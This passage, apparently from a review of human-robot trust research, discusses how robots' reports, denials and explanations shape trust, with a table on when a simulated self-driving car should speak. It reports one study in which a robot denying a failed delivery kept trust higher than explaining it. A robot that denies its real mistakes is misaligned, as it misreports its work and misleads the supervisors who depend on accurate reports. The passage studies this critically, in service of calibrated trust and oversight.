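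A robot's words can also change how much people trust it when its reliability stays the same. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) found that after a failed delivery, a robot was more likely to keep a person's trust high if it denied having made a mistake than if it explained the failure, because people blamed something else. The paper recommends using denial only when it is true. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a firefighting game with 38 players in which a robot teammate declined to help right away. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained why, but recovered better when it did. That recovery is desirable if the robot had good reason to refuse, but if it had simply malfunctioned, the same explanation would restore unwarranted trust.

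A robot's performance affects people's trust more than its expressions do. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust rose quickly after successes and fell sharply after failures, and expressive sounds and faces only partly repaired beliefs about the robot's reliability. 90% of participants were willing to try again after one failure, and 63% were willing after two.

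A better experiment would give the same style of report to two robots, one that succeeds in 90% of its attempts and one that succeeds in 60%, without telling participants which is which. Good reports should widen the gap between how much people rely on each robot. If the reports raise reliance on both robots equally, they are only making people more trusting. Sheidlower and colleagues found a hint that people's confidence was poorly calibrated even with accurate numbers. When people were most confident that a robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%.

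### When to report, and in how much detail

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested the timing of a self-driving car's speech with 41 people, who rode in a simulated car wearing virtual-reality headsets. One version of the car spoke at every event. The selective version spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, following a plan the researchers fixed in advance. Participants rated each event from 1 to 7. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the car that always spoke.

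| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective version | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with pauses | At once | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with pauses | 20 seconds later | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
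| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | 20 seconds later | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |

Waiting made messages less intrusive without a significant loss of usefulness. Silence was also less intrusive, but people rated it less useful, as expected when there was no message to rate. Overall, the average interruption score fell from 3.71 to 2.14, while trust stayed about the same (4.95 and 4.96). In the emergency vehicle case, both versions gave the same message at the same moment, but their interruption scores still differed by half a point, so differences of that size mean little.

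These results apply to passengers, who could not intervene. A supervisor with a stop button needs the announcement before the robot moves, and a delay of 20 seconds would make it useless. Explanations of the cause can usually wait until the robot has stopped and the person has time to read them.

Silence also leaves people unsure whether a machine has detected something. One of Hamid and colleagues' participants wanted the car to mention the emergency vehicle because this "confirms that the car noticed the event too". The problem is more serious with a robot that reports only failures, because it is silent both when all is well and when it has failed without detecting it. At the setting Wang and colleagues used, RONAR kept about 30 key events per recording and missed 38% of the failures, so an alert based on those events could easily come late or not at all. A short confirmation at the end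 of each subtask, backed by a gripper reading or a photograph, would let a supervisor tell success from an undetected failure.

The right amount of detail also depends on the reader's task. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) notes that robots' explanations sometimes fail to improve understanding or decisions, and that offering several levels of explanation has helped people understand. RONAR's three modes fit this approach, but its developers did not compare them. A sensible study would compare reports at every step with a system that gives one sentence before each change of subtask, an alert when sensor readings conflict with the plan, and the full record on request. It should count how many mistakes people catch, because the ratings in *When2Talk* show that people can find a quieter system more pleasant without finding it more useful.
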